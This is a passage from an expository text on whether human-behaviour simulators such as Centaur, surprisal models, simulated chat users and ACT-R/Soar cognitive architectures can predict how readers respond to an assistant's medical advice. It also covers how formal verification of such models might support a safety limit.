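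In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, players work out an unstated rule for sorting cards and adjust when the rule changes. The test was not in Centaur's fine-tuning data, and Centaur did worse than a model built for the task at predicting people's next choice and at simulating their behavior. It kept using old rules and dropped current ones far more often than people do.

These are small tests on three laboratory games, but they are directly relevant to any guarantee that covers more than the next message. Taking the tablet is a kind of reversal task for Ben. He takes it for months because his doctor told him to, then begins to feel tired, and the simulator has to predict when he will stop. A simulator that mostly repeats the last action would be right about nearly every day of his treatment but would not help predict the day he stops.

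### Whether Centaur uses what it reads

A model can also score well by using the wrong information. If someone has pressed J on nine of the last ten trials, J is a good guess for the next one even without information about the task. Xie and Zhu argued in 2025 that Centaur may have learned such shortcuts. In four experiments, they removed parts of the prompt, at the extreme leaving only the history of choices, and Centaur kept much of its accuracy.

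Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur further on the four tasks where it had done best. They deleted the instructions in one condition and everything except the participant's key presses in another. In a third, they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. A model that followed instructions would have answered J throughout and scored badly, since the participants had never received that order.

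Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks, both with the misleading instruction and with no instructions. With only the keys, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand the instructions. But it did significantly better with the full original prompt than in any of the altered conditions, so it was using some of the information they had removed.

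The instruction to press J is the closest thing in this dispute to a test of a reader model, because it tests whether changing a text changes the predicted behavior. Almost anyone told to press J would do so, and a simulator that fails to predict this would probably also miss the effect of a line about ringing the pharmacist. But the design weakens the conclusion, because the transcript also contained the person's real choices, which soon included keys other than J. After a few of those, a sensible observer would conclude that this person was ignoring the instruction, and would predict accordingly. A fairer test would let the simulator run freely, with no human choices in the transcript to contradict the instruction.

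The broadest check on the shortcut argument comes from Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They fine-tuned fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 in almost the same way, and then took eight of them and stripped parts out of the prompts in 27 experiments. Their measure is the share of the learned information that remains:

R = (ln k − NLL after removal) / (ln k − NLL with the full prompt),

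where k is the number of options and ln k is the score for guessing. With two options, guessing scores 0.69. If the full prompt gives 0.44 and the stripped prompt 0.57, about half of the information is left.

Removing the instructions left R at 0.84. Shortening the instructions to a bare list of possible responses and replacing the content of each trial with placeholders, such as "some points" for a number of points, while keeping the layout, lowered R to −0.12. Deleting the trials' text as well, leaving only the choices, lowered it to −0.26. Masking what participants saw and the feedback they got accounted for 75.7 percent of the total loss from the first condition to the last.

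Xie and Zhu's argument therefore fails as a general claim, at least for models trained like Centaur. Their finding held in the two tasks with dependent trials that they examined, but across the 27 experiments, models given only the choice history did worse than guessing. A model that merely lacked information could guess and score zero, so these models were making confident errors. Part of the drop may come from prompts unlike anything in their training, so its size should be interpreted with some caution.

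Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This barely changed the fine-tuned models' predictions in the odd-one-out task, where the order carries no information. It did change them in a task where each offer depends on the person's previous answer, so the models had apparently learned when order matters.

Liu and Ding's point about instructions still holds. The models lost only 16 percent of what they had learned when the instructions were deleted, in line with the earlier result. This small loss is unsurprising in Psych-101, where a few trials usually make the task obvious, but it is a problem for a reader model, whose input may be a single passage with no trials after it.

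### What fine-tuning adds in familiar and new experiments

The fourteen models ranged from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, and size mattered little within the experiments they had trained on. An 8-billion-parameter model matched the researchers' own reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur when the added matrices had rank 4, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched it when they had rank 32. Fine-tuning a model made about ten times as much difference as its size. In a close comparison of eight models, the best and worst were only 0.028 nats apart.

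On 18 experiments from outside the training set, the same eight models spanned 0.244 nats, from 0.788 to 1.033, and the larger ones were clearly better. All fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning on familiar experiments, but only three did so on the new ones. For most of the fine-tuned models, training on 10.7 million human choices helped less on unfamiliar experiments than using a larger language model would have.

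This does not show that Centaur fails to transfer to new tasks, since it has 70 billion parameters and beat plain Llama on the new tasks Binz and colleagues tried. The same group had seen this tendency in an 8-billion-parameter version of Centaur, which did well near its training data but generalized less robustly beyond them. Transfer seems to depend on model size. More data from the same experiments would probably add little, since each doubling of the training set gave Oh and Gobet's largest model a smaller gain than the last, down to 0.008 nats. Oh and Gobet suspect that a wider range of experiments would help more, but they did not test this.

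They recommend using such models to estimate an experiment's *noise ceiling*, which is how predictable the behavior in it is. They consider the estimates trustworthy for the kinds of experiment in Psych-101 and unvalidated for other kinds, so the estimates are unvalidated for how patients respond to an assistant's answers.

Even the narrow band on familiar tasks can hide differences that matter for a safety limit. For the mixed group of users like Ana and users like Ben, a simulator that gives everybody the average 0.5 percent chance of stopping has an expected NLL of 0.031. One that gives users like Ana a zero chance and users like Ben a 5 percent chance has an expected NLL of 0.020. The gap is about 0.012 nats, less than half of the spread that Oh and Gobet reasonably treat as a near tie. Yet only the better simulator would stop a verifier from sending Ben the text. Average NLL is a poor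 guide here because it gives little weight to rare events.

### Prediction without a theory

Some psychologists object less to Centaur's scores than to Binz and colleagues presenting it as a step toward a unified theory of the mind. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, value Psych-101 as a resource but raise three objections. First, nobody had put Centaur through severe tests, which check for the particular effects that distinguish one psychological theory from another. Second, Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, so it behaves in wildly implausible ways when researchers make simple changes to an experiment or give it absurd instructions. Third, even if it behaved like a person in those cases, predicting behavior successfully would not explain it.

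Memory limits are particularly important when modeling readers. People hold about three or four items in working memory and lose them when distracted. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) note in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that Centaur has no such limit or decay, because it can look back at any part of its prompt. A warning in the ninth paragraph of an answer is as available to Centaur as one in the first, but it is less available to a tired patient reading on a phone.

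LAPITHS is a framework for deciding when a model's human-like output justifies calling the model human-like inside. The researchers warn against an "ascription fallacy", which is explaining a machine by the theory that explains humans because its output matches theirs. The LAPITHS score combines how many of the mechanisms in a theory of the task a model has, how many kinds of ability it covers, and how well it matches human performance. On the two-step task, Centaur scored 0.17 for mechanism, 0.37 for breadth and 0.96 for performance. Its total was 0.42 out of 1 because mechanism counts for half. The total depends on judgment calls about the weights and about which mechanisms people use, although it stayed between 0.32 and 0.51 when the researchers varied the weights by 30 percent.

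The researchers also tried to match Centaur without fine-tuning. Five general language models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, received information about the reward structure of the two-step task through a retrieval system. They scored between 0.54 and 0.58, against Centaur's 0.51 (lower is better). This is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers estimated probabilities by calling each model 150 times per decision, and they concede that the resulting scores are not directly comparable with Centaur's, which were computed directly. In a control that withheld the current trial's reward from the retrieved material, the two models tested scored 0.669 and 0.688, close to guessing. Real players learn that reward only after choosing, so the main comparison may have given the models information that the players lacked.

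Namazova and colleagues observe that a simulator can be useful without explaining anything. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without modeling how they fold. A verifier could likewise accept an opaque model of readers if it generated the right behavior. But without a theory or mechanism to inspect, only tests can show where the model stops being reliable, and Oh and Gobet's results suggest that models like Centaur become unreliable not far beyond the kinds of experiments they were trained on. Centaur remains at Level 1 of the ranking by Dalrymple and colleagues. It may be most useful for reaching higher levels indirectly, as a benchmark that helps researchers find and improve models that people can understand.

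### From listed options to open text

Binz and colleagues note that Psych-101 consists largely of learning and decision tasks, and that its participants come disproportionately from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries. It excludes experiments whose pictures or sounds could not be replaced with text, and it mostly lacks facts about each participant, such as age and personality. They hope to add these facts, along with more psycholinguistics, social psychology and economic games.

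The form of the data is a larger obstacle for a reader model than these gaps. The verifier wants to vary the text x in K(s' | s, x), but in a typical Psych-101 transcript every participant reads the same prose, and only a number, card or payoff changes from trial to trial. The participant then chooses from a short list of keys. Centaur could therefore learn a lot about how choices depend on rewards but very little about how they depend on wording. For example, such data doesn't show how responses differ when one person reads a fact about tiredness in a reassuring paragraph and another reads it in a blunt one.

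The researcher who lists the options also makes part of the prediction. To ask whether Ben will carry on, ring the pharmacist or stop, the researcher must already have thought of stopping. Real readers can do things nobody listed, such as halving the dose, taking a relative's tablets or asking a different chatbot. A simulator that only assigns probabilities to the listed options cannot predict those actions.

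Oh and Gobet describe three later projects that trained on other material. Be.FM used behavioral science literature, Socrates used large social-science surveys with demographic details about the respondents, and HumanLLM used social media text. Socrates should have more information about who is answering, but surveys still offer fixed options. Be.FM may have the same problem as the Columbia twins did with the default effect, where knowledge of the published finding did not produce the behavior in a new setting. HumanLLM is the closest to the problem of modeling readers, since people on social media write in their own words, often in response to something they have read. Like chat logs, though, posts can miss what people do offline.

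The best data for fitting a reader model would come from randomly assigning people texts that differ in known ways and recording what they do afterward.

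## Predicting what a particular text does to a reader

Researchers can't easily record what readers do at home, so they usually measure something that happens sooner, such as how long the eyes rest on a word, how an answer on a questionnaire shifts, or what the person types next. For Ben, these are steps toward the outcome in the specification. He reads the answer about tiredness, takes some of it in, thinks better or worse of the tablet, perhaps writes back, and then keeps taking it or stops. Learned models predict some of these steps much better than others.

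### Reading effort

A language model can help predict reading effort without playing a person at all, because the theory needs only a probability for each word. The *surprisal* of a word w is minus the logarithm of its probability given the words before it:

S(w) = −log₂ P(w | context).

Suppose the assistant writes "Keep taking the tablet unless your doctor tells you to", and a language model gives "stop" a probability of 1/2 as the next word and "pause" a probability of 1/32. The surprisal of "stop" is 1 bit and that of "pause" is 5 bits. According to surprisal theory, the effort of processing a word is proportional to its surprisal. The theory holds that a reader considers several interpretations of an unfinished sentence, each with some probability, and that every new word shifts those probabilities. The size of the shift can be shown to equal the word's surprisal.

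Researchers test the theory by timing readers word by word, either with an eye tracker or by having them press a key to reveal each word (*self-paced reading*). *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (Shain, Meister and colleagues, 2024) analyzed more than 2.2 million data points from six English data sets and found that reading time rose linearly with surprisal. In a rival theory, reading time depends on the probability itself, because readers start processing expected words early. A 1-in-5,000 word should then take hardly longer than a 1-in-50 word, since readers expect neither. If surprisal is the right measure, the difference in reading time between those two words should be as large as the difference between a certain word and a 1-in-100 word. Brothers and Kuperberg found support for the rival theory in a controlled experiment in 2021, but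 a 2026 replication with eye tracking found the logarithmic pattern, according to the entry *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic* in FORRT's register of replications.

The result now extends to Mandarin, where two earlier studies had found no reliable effect. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading Chinese*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained their own Chinese language models and found that surprisal improved predictions on all three eye-tracking datasets they tried.

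Readers reliably spend longer on less predictable words, but the effect is small. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) cites an estimate of about two milliseconds of extra reading time per bit of surprisal, as measured by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. At that rate, a reader would spend about 8 milliseconds longer on "pause" than on "stop".

### Whether larger models fit worse

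Until about 2020, better language models tended to produce surprisals that matched reading times more closely. Researchers then found that in the Pythia family of models, the match improves until a model has trained on about 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and then declines, even though the model keeps getting better at predicting text.

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that reading times mostly reflect simple statistics about neighboring words. An *n-gram* model predicts a word from counts of short sequences, and a bigram model uses only the previous word. They argue that readers have too little time to integrate the preceding words fully into the meaning of the sentence, because a first pass over a word typically takes under 250 milliseconds and planning the next eye movement takes more than 100 of those.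 Across three families of models, those whose surprisals were most similar to bigram surprisals also matched first-pass reading times best. The correlation between similarity to bigram surprisals and fit to reading times ranged from 0.967 to 0.993.

Zhu and colleagues tested the idea on their Chinese models, which were trained on the same 30 billion tokens and differ only in size. The table shows how much the fit to total reading time improves when surprisal is added to word length and frequency as a predictor. The score grows with the amount of data, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

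| Reading material | 14 million parameters | 160 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,506 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 508 | 396 |
| Wikipedia-style passages | 100 | 100 | 28 |

Larger models fit worse on the news and encyclopedia texts but better on the novel. Models that resembled n-grams more closely fit the news and encyclopedia texts better, but this resemblance did not explain the results on the novel. So we can't say in general that larger models fit worse, and a developer who checked only one set of readers could conclude that they fit better or that they fit worse.

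One proposed cause is that large models are trained on far more text than any person reads, so rare words are less surprising to them than to people, and they underestimate how long people spend on those words. This matters for medical text. A large model may expect the word "diuretic" in an answer about blood pressure tablets, while Ben may never have seen it. However, Michaelov and Levy note that more powerful models are better at predicting some other signs of language processing.

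Recent refinements add little. A language model builds each prediction layer by layer, and Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, measured how far through the network each word's probability settles. People read late-settling words more slowly than equally surprising words that settle early. Across eight English data sets, adding this measure improved predictions of reading time about a third as much as adding the model's uncertainty about the next word. When they treated the data sets as a sample of all possible ones, the average gain was no longer distinguishable from zero, although a stricter comparison with scrambled layers still favored the measure.

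### Sentences that people have to reread

Surprisal does much worse on *garden-path sentences*, which lead the reader into one interpretation and then turn out to need another. An example is "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef." Most people take "fed" as the main verb and get stuck at "was", but the sentence means that somebody fed the girl lamb. Adding "who was" before "fed" removes the ambiguity, so the difference in reading time between the two versions measures how much the misreading slows the reader.

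In self-paced reading, the misleading version slows readers by more than 300 milliseconds over three words. GPT-2 assigns those words about 4 more bits of surprisal in the misleading version, which at 2 milliseconds per bit predicts a delay of 8 milliseconds. The model correctly predicts which version is harder but underestimates the delay by a factor of nearly 40.

Timkey, Dillon and Linzen asked whether language models avoid being misled by tracking more interpretations than people can. They used models that build explicit grammatical analyses of a sentence, and varied the number of analyses the model could hold at once from 1 to 1,000. Limiting the model to a few analyses increased the predicted delay, but the delay remained far too small, even when the researchers discarded every analysis that allowed the right reading. The model still gave "was" too high a probability in a sentence where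 the word was ungrammatical under its current interpretation.

In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (August 2026) recorded the eye movements of 368 people reading difficult sentences and compared them with 409 versions of surprisal from many language models. When readers moved forward from the critical word, surprisal accounted for most of their delay. None of the 409 versions accounted for how often readers went back or how long they then spent rereading. The researchers suggest that going back reflects a separate process of repairing a mistaken analysis of the sentence, which next-word probabilities do not capture.

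An assistant could easily write such a sentence about medicine: "If you stop the tablet can no longer protect you." Many readers will first take it as "if you stop the tablet". They will recover the warning if they go back, but a tired reader may not bother. A surprisal model would predict a few extra milliseconds of reading time on "can", but not whether Ben would go back and recover the warning. Reading times also don't record what a person understood at the end, which matters more to the specification than how long they took to read it.

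### Changes of belief

Researchers can measure whether a message changes minds by running a survey experiment. They randomly assign people to read the message or not, ask both groups the same question afterward, and take the difference between their answers as the effect. A simulator can forecast that difference by answering as members of each group.

Such a forecast can be right about the order of several messages and wrong about the size of every effect, as surprisal is with garden-path sentences. Suppose three versions of the tablet answer lead 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 percent of users to stop. A simulator that predicts 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 percent correlates perfectly with the true rates, and so does one that predicts 1.6, 3.2 and 6.4 percent. An assistant that only had to pick the safest version could use either. A verifier with a 1 percent limit would wrongly approve the third version with the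 first simulator and would block all three with the second. A high correlation between predicted and real effects therefore doesn't show whether a simulator can enforce a limit.

A simulator that exaggerates a text's effects makes the verifier stricter when those effects are harmful, but more lenient when they are beneficial. Suppose 1.6 percent of users stop after the plain answer, and adding a line about ringing the pharmacist lowers the figure to 1.2. A simulator that predicts 0.8 will get the new version approved, although the true rate is still over the limit.

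The outcome an experiment measures also matters. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which pooled seven studies, notes that their outcome measures may differ in how close they come to actual behavior. Ratings of how effective a message seems can overstate its success, because people give answers they think are desirable or respond to a situation they only imagine. A simulator fitted to such ratings would learn the same overstatement. For Ben, a more useful measure would be whether he took the tablet this morning.

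### Simulated users in conversation

A user who writes back gives the assistant a chance to correct a misunderstanding. Developers already train and test assistants with simulated users, usually by prompting an assistant model with a persona. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) lists problems with these simulated users, including less varied language, a tendency to agree, and personas that fade over many turns. It argues for using base models, which also predicted people better on Psych-201.

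Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, attribute much of simulators' inaccuracy to the persona, because the simulator fills in whatever the persona leaves out with generic behavior. Their method starts from a real conversation. One model describes what the user wanted and how they tend to phrase requests and react to answers. A simulator then plays that user in a new conversation, and a judge model compares the result with the original and explains what the description missed. The first model rewrites the description, and the cycle repeats.

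The judge rated how faithfully the simulator reproduced the user on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average rating rose from 3.41 to 4.93 after one round and to 6.10 after ten. The researchers also trained a small model, UserRepGen-4B, to write improved descriptions straight away. Its descriptions led to more faithful simulations than those written by GPT-5.5, a much larger OpenAI model.

These scores measure how well a description can reproduce a conversation that its writer has already read, but a verifier has to deal with conversations that have not happened. The researchers report that the descriptions also help on new tasks, which is closer to what a verifier needs. However, two of their seven data sets contain simulated users, and one model played the user, the assistant and the judge in the evaluation, although a study of human preferences supported its judgments. They also kept only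 safe English conversations in which the user wrote at least four times, which would exclude somebody who reads one answer, closes the app and throws the tablets away.

### Persona drift

Simulated users also tend to lose their assigned character as a conversation goes on, which researchers call *persona drift*. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had four language models play a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day, in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. After every four turns, four judge models filled in a standard questionnaire for observers of ADHD symptoms, using only the latest stretch of conversation.

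Repeating the full persona during the conversation reduced the rate of drift by 35 to 38 percent compared with doing nothing, and a short reminder to stay in character reduced it by 22 to 27 percent. The best method, which cut drift by 87 percent, used another model to identify symptoms the student was showing too much or too little and write a specific correction. No method eliminated drift, and intervening only when it appeared worked no better than intervening on a fixed schedule.

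Earlier work that the researchers cite found that a model drifting from its persona can still answer correctly when asked about that persona directly. If a developer asked a simulated Ben how he felt about the tablet, he might say he never wanted it, even while he was becoming steadily more agreeable in the conversation.

A simulated student can drift less without becoming more accurate. The corrections steered each one back toward the symptoms it showed in its first four turns, and there was no real student to compare it with, so a model could be steady and wrong from the start. Real people also change during a conversation. If a good explanation persuades Ben that the tablet is worth taking, a correction that restores his original reluctance makes the simulation worse. The simulator has to separate changes caused by the text from changes caused by the model forgetting its role, but both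 count as drift in the questionnaire scores.

### Simulated users against real ones

*TRACER* (2026), which presents a method for training simulated users, compares real and simulated users on whether they "converted", the marketing term for doing what the seller hopes for. This outcome is separate from the wording of the conversation. Of the real users, 51.24 percent converted. When general-purpose language models played the users, the rate ranged from 5.8 to 79.7 percent depending on the model. The models matched the real outcome of individual conversations 50 to 59 percent of the time, while guessing "yes" every time would have been right about 51 percent of the time. Models built for role-play converted only 9.9 to 26.2 percent of the time, so staying in character did not make them behave like real customers.

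Training on real conversations and their outcomes helped. The versions of *TRACER* trained to match both the course of a conversation and its result agreed with real outcomes better than another method trained on the same data.

Training a simulator on real conversations does not ensure that it predicts behavior well if the reward is for sounding human. Li, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues*, built a simulated customer for telephone marketing of financial products from 72,296 real calls. Their training rewards coherent, natural speech that fits the customer's profile, and withholds part of the reward when a reply closely resembles the customer's previous one, although real customers who want to end a call often repeat themselves. They estimated the movement between topics from the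 calls, but set the chance of staying on the same topic from one turn to the next by hand, at 10 percent. These choices suit their purpose of producing varied practice material for call-center systems, but would be a poor basis for forecasting how many customers take out a loan.

### From a reply to an action

None of the reading, persuasion or conversation data in these studies records whether someone went on taking a medicine. A developer might try to bridge the gap by predicting what Ben believes after reading and then how people with that belief behave:

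K(stopped | s, x) = Σ_b P(stopped | b, s) · P(b | s, x),

where b is a belief that a survey could measure. Suppose the answer leaves 20 percent of users like Ben thinking that the tablet isn't worth the tiredness, that 25 percent of those stop, and that nobody else does. The result is the 5 percent from before. A simulator that puts the first figure at 10 percent and the second at 5 percent arrives at 0.5 percent, and the verifier approves the answer. The second mistake is easy to imagine in a simulator whose people check official guidance before acting, as Weatherhead and colleagues found.

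The formula also assumes that the text affects Ben's behavior only through the beliefs in the survey. But reading in the answer that the tablet causes tiredness might change his behavior without changing those beliefs. He may have believed it for months, and this may be the first time anyone has agreed with him.

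## Cognitive architectures as models whose rules can be read

A *cognitive architecture* is a program that models the parts of the mind its designers believe work the same way in every task, such as memory, perception and the choice of the next action. To model a task, a researcher writes down the knowledge it requires, mostly as facts and if-then rules, and the architecture runs them. Anyone who doubts a prediction can trace it to a rule, a fact or a number and dispute that. Such models could therefore reach Level 3 in the ranking by Dalrymple and colleagues.

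The two best-known architectures are ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational), which the psychologist John Anderson developed, and Soar. Researchers use ACT-R mainly to model human behavior and Soar mainly to build general AI agents. *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood* (2024) counts about 1,000 publications on ACT-R and calls it the most broadly validated architecture in psychology.

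### Modules, buffers and rules in ACT-R

ACT-R consists of modules that run at the same time. A goal module tracks what the person is trying to do, a visual module takes in what they see, a manual module moves their hands, and a declarative module stores facts. Each module has a *buffer* that holds one *chunk* at a time. A chunk is a small record with labeled slots. For example, a chunk about Ben's tablet might have "tablet" in its cause slot and "tiredness" in its effect slot.

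The procedural module holds the if-then rules, called *production rules*. These rules can test only what is in the buffers, so a stored fact cannot affect behavior until the declarative module puts it in a buffer. *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R* (Gall and Frühwirth, 2017) gives the example of a child who has just learned to count. The goal buffer holds the current number, say 3, and the retrieval buffer holds the fact that 4 comes after 3. One rule matches both, changes the current number to 4 and starts a retrieval of the number after 4. When that fact reaches the retrieval buffer, the rule matches again.

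In each cycle, the procedural module compares its rules with the buffers. If several match, it usually picks the one with the highest *utility*, a learned score that rises when using the rule leads to a reward. The rule takes about 50 milliseconds to fire and can change a buffer, clear it or send a request to a module. The modules work on their requests while the next cycle runs. If no rule matches, the procedural module waits for a buffer to change.

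A toy model of Ben could have three rules. When it is time for the tablet, the first rule starts a memory search for a reason to take it. The second rule makes the model take the tablet if the search finds a reason, and the third makes it leave the tablet in the box if the search finds none.

### How ACT-R remembers and forgets

Whether the reason arrives depends on the *activation* of its chunk, which is higher for facts the person has met often and recently. The base-level activation is

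B = ln(Σⱼ tⱼ^(−d)),

where tⱼ is the time in seconds since the person's j-th encounter with the fact, and d is the decay rate, usually 0.5. Suppose Ben met the reason 1, 10 and 100 seconds ago. The three terms are 1, 0.32 and 0.10, their sum is 1.42, and B is about 0.35. The full activation A adds a boost from whatever is in the buffers, which is left out here so that A equals B. The probability of retrieving the chunk is

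P = 1 / (1 + exp((τ − A)/s)),

where τ is a threshold and s sets the amount of noise. With τ = 0 and s = 0.4, Ben recalls the reason about 70 percent of the time. The retrieval takes

T = F · exp(−A),

which is 0.7 seconds if the scaling constant F is one second. The toy model therefore gives Ben a 30 percent chance of leaving the tablet in its box.

A day after a single reading, the activation has fallen to −5.7. With τ still at 0, the chance of recall is less than one in a million. With τ at −5, it is 15 percent, or 74 percent if the assistant's answer gave the reason three times. The model therefore predicts that repeating a reason makes recall more likely, but the size of the effect depends on τ, and researchers commonly choose such values to fit the data from the task they are modeling. So a psychologist could agree with all three rules and still not know what the model should predict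 for Ben.

### Soar's decision cycle

Soar acts through *operators*, such as "ring the pharmacist". *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes how Soar chooses one. Some rules add inferences to working memory, others propose operators, and others create preferences among them, such as that one is better than another or that one should be rejected. These rules can fire in parallel. Soar then selects a single operator, and further rules carry it out.

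The process fails when no rule proposes an operator, when the preferences do not settle the choice, or when no rule can carry out the selected operator. In Soar, each such failure is an *impasse*. Soar then creates a *substate*, a temporary workspace that records what went wrong, and runs the same decision cycle there until it resolves the impasse.

Suppose Ben's rules propose both stopping the tablets and ringing the pharmacist, with no preference between them. In the substate, Soar could work through the consequences of each and find that ringing costs little. It would then compile that reasoning into a new rule, a process called *chunking*, so that a simulated Ben in the same situation would later ring without deliberating. (Soar's name for a learned rule is also "chunk", which has nothing to do with the records in ACT-R's buffers.)

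| | ACT-R | Soar |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | A fixed set of buffers with one chunk each | A network of facts with no size limit |
| Unit of action | One rule | One operator, put together from several rules |
| When no knowledge applies | Waits for a buffer to change | Opens a substate and reasons about the problem |
| Long-term facts | One declarative memory | One memory for facts and another for past episodes |
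| Learning new rules | Merges two rules that fire in a row, and uses the result only after many repetitions | Compiles the reasoning in a substate and can use the result at once |

According to Laird, Soar's unlimited working memory makes complex agents easier to build but makes the architecture less likely to capture how people manage short-term memory. To model closely how people learn procedures, he and his colleagues had to change Soar so that it learns a rule several times before using it. ACT-R is the better starting point for modeling a reader who loses track of a long answer, and the architecture-based model that comes closest to simulating a reader uses it.

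### Reading as a series of retrievals

Lewis and Vasishth (2005) used ACT-R to build a theory of how people understand sentences. In their account, a reader stores the phrases of a sentence as chunks and has to retrieve earlier ones to connect them with later words. At "wants" in "The doctor who treated your mother wants you to keep taking the tablet", the reader has to retrieve the verb's subject, "doctor". But "mother" is also a singular noun, and the reader saw it more recently.

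The boost that was left out of the earlier calculation produces the competition between the two nouns. In full,

A = B + Σⱼ Wⱼ (S − ln nⱼ),

where each j is a retrieval cue such as "singular noun", Wⱼ is the weight of the cue, S is the maximum strength of an association, and nⱼ is the number of chunks that match the cue. If a single cue with weight 1 matches two nouns instead of one, activation falls by ln 2, so the retrieval takes twice as long. Because activation is also noisy, the reader sometimes retrieves "mother" and briefly has the wrong person recommending the tablet. Lewis, Vasishth and Van Dyke (2006) argue that interference of this kind, together with decay and a very narrow focus of attention, accounts for reading times and for both the abilities and the severe limits of human comprehension.

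The original model was a small, hand-built parser that covered few sentence types. *Parsing as a Cue-Based Retrieval Model* (Dotlačil, 2021) combines the same memory principles with a more general parsing method and tests the resulting model on a self-paced reading experiment, an eye-tracking experiment and a corpus of reading times. The model predicts both reading times and regressions (eye movements back to earlier words), whereas surprisal failed to account for regressions in the eye-movement study by Timkey, Huang and colleagues. The two projects used different sentences, so this is only a hint that a memory model can account for reading behavior that next-word probabilities don't.

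Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. In a dissertation on aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke, Lisson built theories of the impairment into the 2005 model and its main rival, the direct-access model. In the direct-access model, every successful retrieval takes about the same time, and delays arise when the reader retrieves the wrong item and has to repair the error. Both models can be written out in full, and researchers have used both widely for readers without impairments. An expert who audits either model's rules will find them reasonable, so choosing between them requires data.

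Both models also cover only grammar. They can predict that Ben will lose track of who wants him to keep taking the tablet, which is closer to the specification than a reading time is, but they can't predict whether he will care what the doctor wants.

### Proofs about cognitive models

A proof needs an exact definition of the model, and for a long time ACT-R had none. In *A Formal Operational Model of ACT-R*, Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski (2021) point out that the published theory is informal and that the standard software determines many of the details, so the program in effect defines the architecture.

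Several groups have written formal definitions of ACT-R, including one that Albrecht and Westphal published in 2014. Gall and Frühwirth's definition leaves out timing, activation and the choice between matching rules, so that it fits many versions of ACT-R. They translated models written in it into Constraint Handling Rules, a programming language with existing tools for analysis. They proved the translation sound and complete, meaning that every step their formal ACT-R allows corresponds to a step of the translated program, and vice versa. The proof relates two formal systems and does not show that ACT-R covers everything a person might do.

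*But does it really do that?* (Langenfeld, Westphal and colleagues, 2018) checks the rules of an ACT-R model for mistakes. The model represents people solving puzzles such as "a is to the left of b; c is to the right of b; is a to the left of c?" The paper encodes the model's first steps as a logical formula that has a solution only if a particular error can occur, then uses an automatic solver to search for a solution. The solver proved that the model could not get stuck in its first six steps, whatever the premises.

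They also checked whether the model built the right mental picture for each of 16 combinations of premises. It failed on one because a rule put the wrong variable in a slot, probably through careless copying and pasting. Nobody had noticed the error, although the model has only about 40 rules, all of them readable. An expert audit of a Level 3 reader model would therefore need mechanical checking as well.

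A year later, *On Formal Verification of ACT-R Architectures and Models* (Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski, 2019) represented the whole architecture as *timed automata*, which are state machines with clocks. On a laptop, a model checker covered every possible run of the 40-rule model in 146 milliseconds and found that it never got stuck. Larger tests used artificial models that add by counting. One with 1,000 stored facts and 999 counting steps took about four minutes, and one with 1,000 rules took 12 seconds. Those 1,000 rules were near copies of one another, one for each counting fact, so the result is a poor guide to checking a research model with 1,000 different rules.

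These automata assume perfect memory, so they always retrieve a stored fact that matches a request. Langenfeld and colleagues observe that an error found under this assumption remains when the model can also forget. But a model that never gets stuck with perfect memory may get stuck when a retrieval fails. Similarly, in the toy model, Ben takes his tablet every day if he never forgets the reason, but may not if he forgets it. The simplified model leaves out forgetting, so it is unsound relative to ACT-R in the sense that Dalrymple and colleagues use.

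The repair is to let any retrieval fail at any time, which the researchers say takes a small change to one automaton. But the verifier would then have to allow for Ben forgetting his reason every morning, so it would never approve an answer. It needs the probability that a retrieval fails, which depends on activation. The 2018 study did include activation in one check, using a straight line in place of ACT-R's logarithm. With the decay rate d at 0.5, the activation of a fact encountered once falls by 1.15 between one second and ten seconds after the encounter, while the straight line falls by 4.5. The approximation was enough to demonstrate the method, but a safety proof would also need a bound on its error.

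### People inside the proof

Two projects have gone further and proved properties of a machine and a person together. *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture* (Eiras, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska, 2019) takes an ACT-R model of a driver on a highway with one other car and turns it into a *Markov chain*, a finite set of states with a probability for each move between them. A model checker can then compute, for example, the probability that the gap to the other car ever drops below a safe distance. One of the paper's sample specifications requires that probability to be less than 0.001, which has the same form as the 1 percent limit on stopping a tablet.

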